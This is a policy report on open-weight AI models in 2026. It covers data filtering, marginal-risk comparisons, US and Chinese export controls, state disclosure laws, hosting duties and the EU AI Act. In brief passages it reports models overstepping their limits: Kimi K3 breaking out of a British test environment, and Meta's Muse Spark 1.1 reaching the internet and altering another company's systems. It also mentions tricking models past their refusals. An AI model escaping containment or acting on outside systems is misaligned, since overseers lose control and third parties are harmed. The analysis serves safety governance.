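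*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that filtering is not a guarantee, because two models can reveal equally little about a subject yet learn it at very different speeds. A filtered model may retain enough chemistry or general biology to pick up the missing part quickly. A lab therefore has to try retraining its model to find out how well the filtering holds, because removing dangerous documents doesn't establish that.

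Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Some biological knowledge appears in a fairly small set of documents. Finding flaws in software, however, draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a lab that wants to sell a good programming model can't remove those skills.

### How Chinese labs handled hacking ability in 2026

Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, respectively, and published the weights of both. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told the journalists Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from a model's training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method could eliminate the risk.

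A lab that publishes weights gives attackers and defenders the same file, so weakening the model for one group weakens it for both. A closed lab can give them different access, as Anthropic did when it let selected organisations use Mythos Preview for defensive security work. MiniMax's plan for a separate Cyber edition of M4 falls in between.

Z.ai took another approach with GLM-5.3, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August. This resembles the custom, described in the first section, of giving software makers time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Advance warning protects organisations that act on it, but it can't cover flaws that users of the model discover later.

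Outsiders can't easily judge how much hacking ability Tencent and Moonshot removed. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of either reduction, and only the labs have the versions from before the change. Outsiders could still measure how well the published models hack and how much training it takes to make them better at it. For example, the British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July could give K3.1 Pro the same tasks and compare the results. They could also check whether K3.1 Pro tries to escape its test environment, since K3 broke out of a British one, though K3 did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

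The labs also have a reason to describe their models as poor at hacking. The reductions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. This makes outside tests more important, though the labs' claims may still be true.

### Published safety reports

OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss are unusually detailed for an open-weight release. They give test scores, name the comparison models and list advice from outside reviewers that the company rejected. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported that Meta had published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. They also found that France's Mistral had a system for filtering inputs but had published no testing of dangerous capabilities. Either company may have improved since.

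Alibaba said its internal tests found no evidence that Qwen4-Max would greatly help users with dangerous tasks. An outsider would need to know the tasks, the scores and the amount of retraining involved to assess that conclusion. The same is true of Tencent's and Moonshot's statements that they reduced their models' hacking ability.

OpenAI therefore gave outsiders more to check than the Chinese labs did in those announcements or Meta did for Llama 4, so a lab's nationality is a poor guide to how well it documents an open release. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for what such a report should contain, and wrote that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

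### Open models in attack and defence

Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that hackers have misused an open-weight model, but the number of countries doesn't show how much the model helped them. They might have managed with another model or ordinary hacking tools. Ding and Anderson also don't say whether the hackers ran their own copies or used DeepSeek's service. This matters because DeepSeek could have closed their accounts on its service.

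Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, closed models refused to help, so the company turned to Z.ai's GLM. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so safeguards meant to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. An open model lets defenders decide for themselves which requests to allow. Hugging Face might also have managed with a closed model if it had arranged special access beforehand, but many smaller organisations will never have that access.

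One attack and one defence aren't enough to show which side gains more overall. Zhang thinks attackers have the advantage for now, because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard against all of them. Defenders may also hesitate to let an unreliable AI system change important software, whereas an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. But a software company can run a model over its own code before releasing it, with full access to the code and nobody trying to stop it. Which advantage matters more probably depends on how quickly organisations repair the flaws they find, and a hospital with old equipment will take longer than a large software company.

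### Why added risk depends on the comparison

Some dangerous information is already on the internet, and people can trick closed models into giving help they are meant to refuse. Publishing a model that gives no more help than people can already get adds little danger, even if someone misuses it. Researchers call the added danger "marginal risk." If a lab counted every possible misuse instead, it would have to withhold almost any useful model, including one weaker than those already available.

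The answer depends largely on what the lab compares its model with. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused, which made gpt-oss look less risky because ordinary attackers could not use that version. Wallace and colleagues meant it as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 through tricks or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. If attackers can't reliably get around o3's refusals in these ways, an open model that scores slightly below the version without refusals may still help them more than the o3 they can use.

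The comparison with open models had the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the malicious training they gave gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. That would make gpt-oss seem to add more to attackers' capabilities than it did.

The comparison can also change while a lab is testing a model. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which SecureBio found to be weaker in biology than the altered gpt-oss. Alibaba and Moonshot then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that these were competitive with it. The new releases reduced the risk that gpt-oss would add, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

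Labs that consider only marginal risk could therefore reach a dangerous level together without any single release adding much risk. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills, experts consider 70 unacceptable, and labs treat an increase of three points as negligible. Seven releases, each scoring three points higher than the last, would bring the score to 71, even though labs would have judged each increase negligible. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that labs also consider a model's absolute risk.

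*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) argues that American labs should develop safer open models because otherwise the world will use riskier Chinese ones. Safer models could protect the many users who would never deliberately remove a safeguard but might weaken one by accident. They would do less against deliberate attackers, who can choose the most useful open model from any lab. One lab's careful filtering keeps dangerous knowledge from attackers only as long as no equally capable open model contains it.

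## What do the American and Chinese governments encourage, permit and restrict?

Both governments say they want their labs to publish open-weight models. American officials have worried mainly that the rest of the world will build on Chinese models, while Chinese officials worry more that their country's best technology will go abroad. In October 2026 China proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of its largest and highest-ranked models, though a lab that publishes the weights for everyone would get the licence almost automatically. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to disclose information but not to ask permission.

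Some of these measures already bind labs, and others are only ideas or drafts. Several apply only when training a model takes more than a certain number of operations (single additions or multiplications).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a lab that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Policy since July 2025 | Encouragement only |
| Ban on American companies using Chinese models | White House officials floated it in July 2026 | Chinese labs would lose American users |
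| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Must publish safety information on models above 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| China's export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Must register before exporting listed technology |
| China's export licences for large models | Draft | Would need a licence, automatic for open releases |

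### Why the White House supports open models

In 2024, under President Biden, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being but monitor their risks. The Trump administration went further in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to each developer but calls on the government to create good conditions for open models. It argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in parts of business and academic research around the world.

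The plan's recommendations were modest and don't require any lab to publish anything. Officials were to make it easier for start-ups and academics to rent computing power, and NTIA was to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan can't have prompted OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, which came out about two weeks later, because Altman had already announced an open model in March.

The plan also directed CAISI to study Chinese models, including how closely their answers follow the Communist Party's positions. As described earlier, CAISI has since published comparisons of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models with American ones. These comparisons may put some buyers off, but they don't stop anyone from using the Chinese models.

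### The June order to Anthropic

The same administration has been much stricter with closed models it considered dangerous. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable and Mythos, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse American AI.

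The department lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. In early July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

An order like this works only while the developer alone holds the weights. American export law also generally does not restrict published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

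American officials who want to stop a dangerous model from spreading therefore have to act before its release. The June order concerned closed models, so it doesn't show how the department would treat an American lab that planned to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. But the order makes it seem unlikely that the government's support for open models would extend to such a release.

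### The idea of banning Chinese models

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, White House officials raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. This was partly a response to the alleged distillation of American models. Supporters of a ban could also cite security, since a company might connect a Chinese model to its own systems. Within days, the industry published its open letter against "premature restrictions".

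Sanctions on particular labs were another possibility. In October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still listed potential American sanctions among the Chinese industry's worries. Sanctions usually forbid doing business with a named firm, whereas a ban on use would apply to American companies whatever their relationship with the developer.

The licence for K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, requires large hosting providers to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot could make that agreement illegal. Sanctions might hardly affect a manufacturer that had downloaded K3 for internal use, because it needs no agreement and pays Moonshot nothing. They would therefore do the most harm to people who use K3 through an American host, even though those users' data never reaches Moonshot.

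Either measure would also be harder to enforce than a ban on physical goods. In July the US Federal Communications Commission banned foreign models of humanoid and four-legged robots, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). Customs officers can stop a robot at a port, but weights are already on servers around the world, and someone can rename or fine-tune a copy. The government would have to find out what companies were running. A large bank would probably obey without an inspection, but a small start-up might risk disobeying.

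There was evidently no general ban by mid-October, when Z.ai was offering its models through Amazon's cloud service. A ban would have pushed some users towards American open models, in line with the Action Plan's aims, but it could also have held back the labs that make them. Thinking Machines, for instance, used text from a Kimi model to train Inkling.

### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and has no exemption for open weights. The law defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which fits a download at least as well as an online service.

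By the time it deploys such a model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, summarise what they found when they assessed the model, and explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft. The word "unreleased" implies that developers may release weights, since the duty to protect them ends once they are public.

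Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, which is harder to do for an open model. A company that runs a closed model may notice an incident in its own records, but a company that has published the weights might never learn of one on someone else's server. It could then appear safer than a closed lab because it detects fewer incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers based the final version largely on California's law but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires developers to get approval before publishing weights.

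### Xi's speech and the talks with Chinese labs

In June and early July 2026, the Chinese Commerce Ministry held meetings with technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to Reuters, which cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the limits could cover open as well as closed models and might apply only to future models. One said officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under China's national security law, and restricting who can invest in AI start-ups.

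Reuters could not learn how any limits on access would work. A group of Chinese legal experts had suggested one scheme in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under it, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the government. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

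On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wanted both openness and control but had not yet decided how to balance them. He points out that Xi's next theme was security and "controllability", and that Chinese officials have used the phrase about openness since a 2017 AI plan, before large language models existed. He therefore disagrees with observers who took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk.

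Webster also argues that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must not have thought them unacceptably risky. This is probably right for the first two. Officials had little time to assess K3, because Moonshot published its weights only 11 days after launching the model, but Moonshot had promised the weights in advance and officials didn't intervene.

He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change the government's mind than dissidents with open models. He doubts that officials fear such dissidents, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use closely monitored platforms, and running the best models takes very expensive equipment. The government's draft two months later supports his view about the threat to computer systems, since the AI tools it proposed to ban from export include some that can attack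 critical infrastructure, and the ministry gave that danger as a reason.

### Which models the October draft would cover

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The government has often used it for industries in which China leads. The July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. In 2020, officials added certain algorithms after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

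On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies (Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export six of the AI technologies at all and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

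One of the entries that would require a licence covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, this includes weights, important saved copies from partway through training, source code, the design of the model and methods for training it or running it faster. A model comes under this entry if it passes any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
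- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

The American government used the first number before China did. It appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, the withdrawn export rule and SB 53. China's Commerce Ministry said it had looked at international practice, so it may have borrowed the figure.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. The ministries list overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests, safety and training efficiency as possible grounds, but they name no official ranking. If officials accepted OpenRouter's list of its most used models, the seven Chinese open-weight models in the top ten in August would all have needed a licence for a new export of their core technology, even those far below two trillion parameters. A model could also need a licence one month and not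 the next because a competitor had pushed it down to eleventh.

Under separate entries on training data, companies could not export a model offered as a service if it was trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class, and would need a licence if it was trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which important data is at most 0.1% of the training data, if the developer meets several other conditions. For a training set of 30 trillion tokens, that limit would be 30 billion tokens.

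The Straits Times presents the two-trillion size test as applying only to models trained on important data. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, lists the data and size tests separately, as does the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. If the law firms are right, a lab that trained only on public web pages would still need a licence for a large enough model.

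The prohibited list includes AI tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they are capable enough and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it scored above certain benchmark thresholds. A general model can have these abilities even if its developer doesn't advertise them, so a lab that plans to publish one has a reason to weaken those abilities first. The steps that Tencent took with Hy4 and Moonshot took with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn are consistent with this.

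### Testing Qwen4-Max against the thresholds

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is above the parameter test's threshold of two trillion, and it uses 71 billion of them for each token. The training test requires a calculation.

A model performs about two operations per active parameter to process one token, because it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the total is

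6 × 71 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

This is about an eighth of the threshold. Alibaba would have needed around 235 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The same assumption gives similar results for other Chinese models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimated operations | At least 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 1.9 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
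| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4T | 95B | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4T | 71B | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74T | 66B | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 5.4 × 10^23 | No | No |

The formula leaves out some computation, such as generating the many practice answers a model produces during later training, so the true figures may be higher. But K3's figure would have to be more than five times higher to matter. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train and that none released by 20 October had reached 10^26.

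The first test therefore covers no currently known Chinese model, while the second covers several of the most important ones. This difference results from the mixture-of-experts design, which labs with few chips favour. A rule based only on training operations would understate the capabilities of such models.

ChinaTalk points out that the parameter test also has a weakness, because a lab could limit a model to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid needing a licence. The ranking test might still cover that model. Alibaba doesn't seem to be planning to limit its models this way, since in September it announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

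On the same assumption, training Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 42 billion, took at most about 10^25 operations each. If this estimate is even roughly right, the duties that California's law sets for individual frontier models don't apply to either. Mixture-of-experts models can be very large without reaching the law's compute threshold, and the law has no second test based on parameters.

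### Which ways of reaching foreign users would need a licence

Whether a Chinese lab needs a licence would depend on how it reaches people abroad. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the principle as separating capabilities such as weights from the products and services built on them. The Commerce Ministry gave more detail in answers to reporters, which IT之家 reprinted. For a model on the restricted list, they work out as follows:

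| What the lab does | Would it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers | No |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Yes, but it could be automatic |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign company | Yes |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Yes, but it could be automatic |
| Shares weights that are already public | No |

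The ministry has not defined a "lightweight" version. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to assume that a model qualifies just because they market it for use on devices.

Suppose a Chinese lab finishes a three-trillion-parameter model after the new catalogue takes effect. It can immediately sell access to customers in Brazil from servers in China. If it wants a Brazilian cloud company to host the model, the lab needs an ordinary licence before handing over the weights. It can also publish the weights, for which the ministry promises a licence as soon as the lab applies. Once the weights are published, the technology is in the public domain, and anyone can download it, including the Brazilian company.

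As written, the draft makes it easier for a lab to give a large model to everyone than to sell it to one foreign partner. This could encourage open releases by labs such as Moonshot, which are short of chips and want foreign companies to run their models. The ministry seems to have intended this, as it said it wanted to support an open-source "ecosystem". It made no comparable concession for solar technology, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

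The promised automatic approval may be less useful than it sounds. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, paraphrases the ministry as saying that exports could proceed "upon registration". But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Shivam also reports Colville's concern that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese labs and foreign cloud companies.

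Automatic licensing also applies only to the restricted list, so a lab could not use it to publish something on the prohibited list. The draft exempts technology on either list once it is public, so the controls would not cover a copy that had already spread, but presumably this wouldn't excuse the company that first exported the technology.

Even an automatic licence would give officials a formal step at which they could stop a release, which they lack now. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. As Webster noted, Beijing already had other ways to stop a company from publishing weights. A licensing system would let it do so through a routine procedure. A foreign company choosing a Chinese model has to consider whether the next version will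 be released too.

### Registration and what followed the consultation

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October 2026, anyone exporting a technology in the draft has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, even if the export had already begun. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Registration is separate from licensing, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that companies don't have to treat the proposed prohibitions and licensing requirements as law yet.

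Companies must register when they transfer ownership of technology to someone abroad, when they allow someone abroad to use technology in China, and when a change puts the technology's owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other situations. ChinaTalk connects the foreign-control rule to Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and China's state planning agency ordered the deal undone the following April. A lab that moves its headquarters abroad may therefore still have to follow the Chinese rules.

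An open release fits the second situation fairly well, since a licence such as MIT gives people everywhere permission to use the weights. It fits the registration form less well, because exporters have to name the recipient, the destination and the expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A published model is free to anyone who wants it. But the form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant for open releases.

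Labs seem to have treated open releases that way. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports. State media had an interest in making the system look painless, and the report gives no model names or waiting times. But the procedure can't have taken long, because the post came only six days after the announcement.

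Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. The company published the weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration began. The model was the best open-weight model in the world at the time, the kind that strict controls would have been most likely to stop a lab from releasing.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 20 November Akin wrote that the scope of both the controls and the registration duty remained unsettled. On 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as proposed. Labs therefore have to register but don't yet need the new licences. MiniMax has promised to release the weights of its M4 model within weeks. Since M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, it may be the next large model to go through the process.

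China has already finalised stricter export rules for some robot software. UA.News reports that from 29 December 2026, companies will need a licence to export certain robots, as well as operating systems, simulators and systems for training AI models for walking robots. The rules cover goods and software with both civilian and military uses. They don't restrict ordinary language models, but they could affect Chinese companies that want to share AI tools for robotics abroad.

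### Did the draft keep Qwen4-Max closed?

Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale on 16 November, the day after the consultation ended, and kept the weights private. The model is large enough to come under the draft, and Alibaba had attended the summer talks about limiting foreign access. The draft or the talks may have influenced its decision to withhold the weights.

The rules don't seem to have forced Alibaba to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max, though. In August, after those talks, it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has just as many parameters. It could have published Qwen4-Max under the registration rule, as Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before. ChinaTalk even thought that the draft gave labs a reason to release their models before the final rules arrived.

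The draft could have affected Alibaba's decision in other ways. Alibaba is larger than Moonshot and has more to lose if it misjudges what officials want, so it might have preferred to wait for the final catalogue. Officials could also have privately asked it to hold back. There is no public evidence of either, and Alibaba's wish to earn money from its cloud service is enough to explain the decision. If Alibaba publishes the weights soon after the ministry settles the rules, caution will become a more plausible explanation.

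### What each government is afraid of losing

The United States has the strongest closed models but fewer widely used open ones. When the White House wrote the Action Plan, it therefore had reason to fear that developers elsewhere would build on Chinese models, and that American companies would lose customers and influence. Publishing the weights of American models helps prevent this. A ban on Chinese models would do little, because it would change what American companies use but leave the rest of the world free to choose.

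China already has those users, but it could lose the work that went into the models and the companies and researchers behind them. This is why its officials blocked the sale of Manus and now propose to require licenses for private transfers of weights, while leaving foreigners free to use Chinese models through an API. An API customer depends on the Chinese developer for every answer, but a foreign company that has the weights can study them, build on them and stop dealing with the developer.

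Each government also shares some of the other's fear. American officials restricted Anthropic's models in June to keep technology from foreign armies, and their controls on chips have the same purpose. China is using access to technology to win friends. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and its Commerce Ministry now promises members easier access to technology for training their own experts and for joint projects. The ministry has also spoken of helping poorer countries develop AI.

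That promise matters less for open weights than for other technology, because once a Chinese lab has published a model, non-member countries can download the same file that members can. The ministry can offer members more only if labs withhold some of their technology, such as the training methods and saved copies that most open releases leave out.

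## How can frontier capabilities be governed when open models follow within months?

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from the public only until someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same things, which by most estimates takes three to eight months. Governments can use that time to prepare defences. They can also require tests before release, put duties on hosting providers, limit access to chips or regulate how people use models. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law that covers open models, but the European Commission's only known action in its first four months of enforcing the rules for these models was to send developers questions.

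### How much time a restriction gains

Restricting a model delays access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model matches it. If an equally capable open model is already available, the restriction causes no delay.

The relevant lag is in the dangerous ability, which can differ from the lag in general ability. In July 2026, for example, Kimi K3 was about three months behind on a general measure but still well below the best closed models at hacking. Open models therefore needed more than three months to match the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

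Restricting access to a frontier model can lengthen the time before open models match it, because competitors can't distil a model they can't use. The restriction adds less time if a second closed lab sells the same capability to anyone who pays.

### Using the interval to prepare

In 2024 NTIA called closed models good indicators of what open models might do later. It recommended auditing the closed models that were ahead of open ones, to give the government some warning. Defenders could then use those closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar.

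Some of this has happened. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary pre-release testing of high-risk models and directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026).

The plan works only if someone notices the dangerous ability when the closed model appears and the developer lets defenders use the model. A remedy also has to exist, and people have to put it in place before an open model has the same ability.

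A few months may be too short to put defences in place. Suppose open models follow after four months, defenders need one month to find the flaws in a widely used program, and its maker needs two to write and test the repairs. Customers then have one month to install them. That may be enough for people using a web browser but not for a hospital with old equipment. Amodei warned that defences against a new virus could take years.

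Attackers cannot use a later model, open or closed, to exploit a flaw that has already been repaired. Defenders could start work earlier if labs alerted them on first finding a dangerous ability in testing, rather than at the model's launch.

### Testing before release

The American testing programme leaves out open-weight models. White House officials told the leading American labs on 4 August that the programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Tech Brew suggests one possible reason is that a safety review would achieve little, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards.

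That is a good argument against testing only the safeguards, but not against testing what an altered copy could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tech Policy Press argues for testing open models as strictly as closed ones and gives Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, which didn't justify testing it less.

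Third Way, an American think tank, wants an independent review of every frontier model before its release in the United States. Such a review needs enough staff and the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI and found that, under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. When a warning comes after release, the developer can still switch off a closed model, but not the copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

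American testers also can't compel a Chinese lab with no business in the United States to cooperate. If the lab sells access to its model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, they can test the model without permission, but they can't delay the release.

### Staged and partial release

A developer can release an open-weight model in stages. It might first sell access through its own service, let defenders examine the model, and later publish the weights with some dangerous skills removed. Several Chinese labs took some of these steps in 2026. The delay gives defenders more time to prepare, and the weakened version gives attackers less to start from.

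Staged release works only until someone leaks the weights, as happened with the first Llama. It also controls only one developer's model, so the remaining stages protect nobody if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Hosting providers and the memory a large model needs

Because so few people can run the largest models themselves, a government could put duties on the companies that do. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, its weights take up

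2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The K3 file that Moonshot distributes is 1.56 terabytes, and a server running the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A typical AI server has eight chips. If each has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does, the server has only 1.13 terabytes. K3 therefore needs at least two such servers, which cost far more than most individuals can afford.

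A government could require hosting providers to check who their customers are, look for signs of attacks, close accounts and report incidents. This would restore much of the control that a developer has over a closed model. It would miss anyone who runs the model privately or uses a host in a country without such rules. Someone can also rent bare servers and install the model, and then the cloud company may know who the customer is but not what the machines are doing. Monitoring would also deter customers who choose open models to keep their data private.

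Compression weakens this control further. The table shows how much memory K3's weights would need at different levels of precision.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fits in 1.13 terabytes? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | No |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | No |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | No |
| 3 | 1.05 terabytes | Barely |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | Yes |

At two bits each, the weights would even fit on the pair of Mac Studio computers that Meta recommends for Muse Spark Open. But such heavy compression usually makes a model noticeably worse, and it would run slowly on those computers. Companies other than the original developer can also compress a model. After the July attack, Hugging Face used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

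Hardware is improving too. Nvidia's GB300 has about twice the memory of the H200, so eight of them can hold K3. Users can also keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but much cheaper.

Smaller successors probably matter most. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the abilities of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, an ability that appears in a closed model in January might reach large open models by the summer and home computers by the following January. Duties on hosts would be useful mainly between that summer and the following January.

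### Limits on chips

Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model and to run one for many customers. If Chinese labs had more chips, their open models might be closer to the frontier, although nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

Moonshot built K3 despite the controls. The Straits Times reports that in July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Either the controls failed to keep those chips from Moonshot, or the company came within a few months of the frontier using chips it could get legally. In both cases, the controls slowed open models but didn't stop them.

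Controls on chip exports to China also don't affect who can run a model once its weights are public, since hosts elsewhere can buy the chips. A shortage of chips may even make a lab more willing to publish its weights.

### Rules on use

Governments can also protect the targets and materials that attackers seek, whichever AI model the attackers use. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for this over limits on release. It points to the role of financial firms, social media platforms that moderate content, security companies that repair software flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA, who can control access to the ingredients of weapons.

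These measures don't depend on how long open models take to catch up, and they also work against attackers who use closed models or human expertise. They are most promising where an attacker needs something physical. A person with instructions for making a virus still has to obtain materials, and a supplier can refuse the order. A hacker needs only a computer and a target with an unpatched flaw, and may live in a country that won't prosecute. Rules on use are therefore less effective against hacking, where open models have already caused the most concern.

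### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which include language models. Arab48 lists the basic duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

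Developers of open-source models that meet certain conditions can skip some of the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption makes sense because people who can download a model can find out much of what the documentation would contain. Licences that restrict large hosts, like K3's, may not meet the conditions.

The relief doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A developer can't recall published weights, so there is more reason to test such a model before release.

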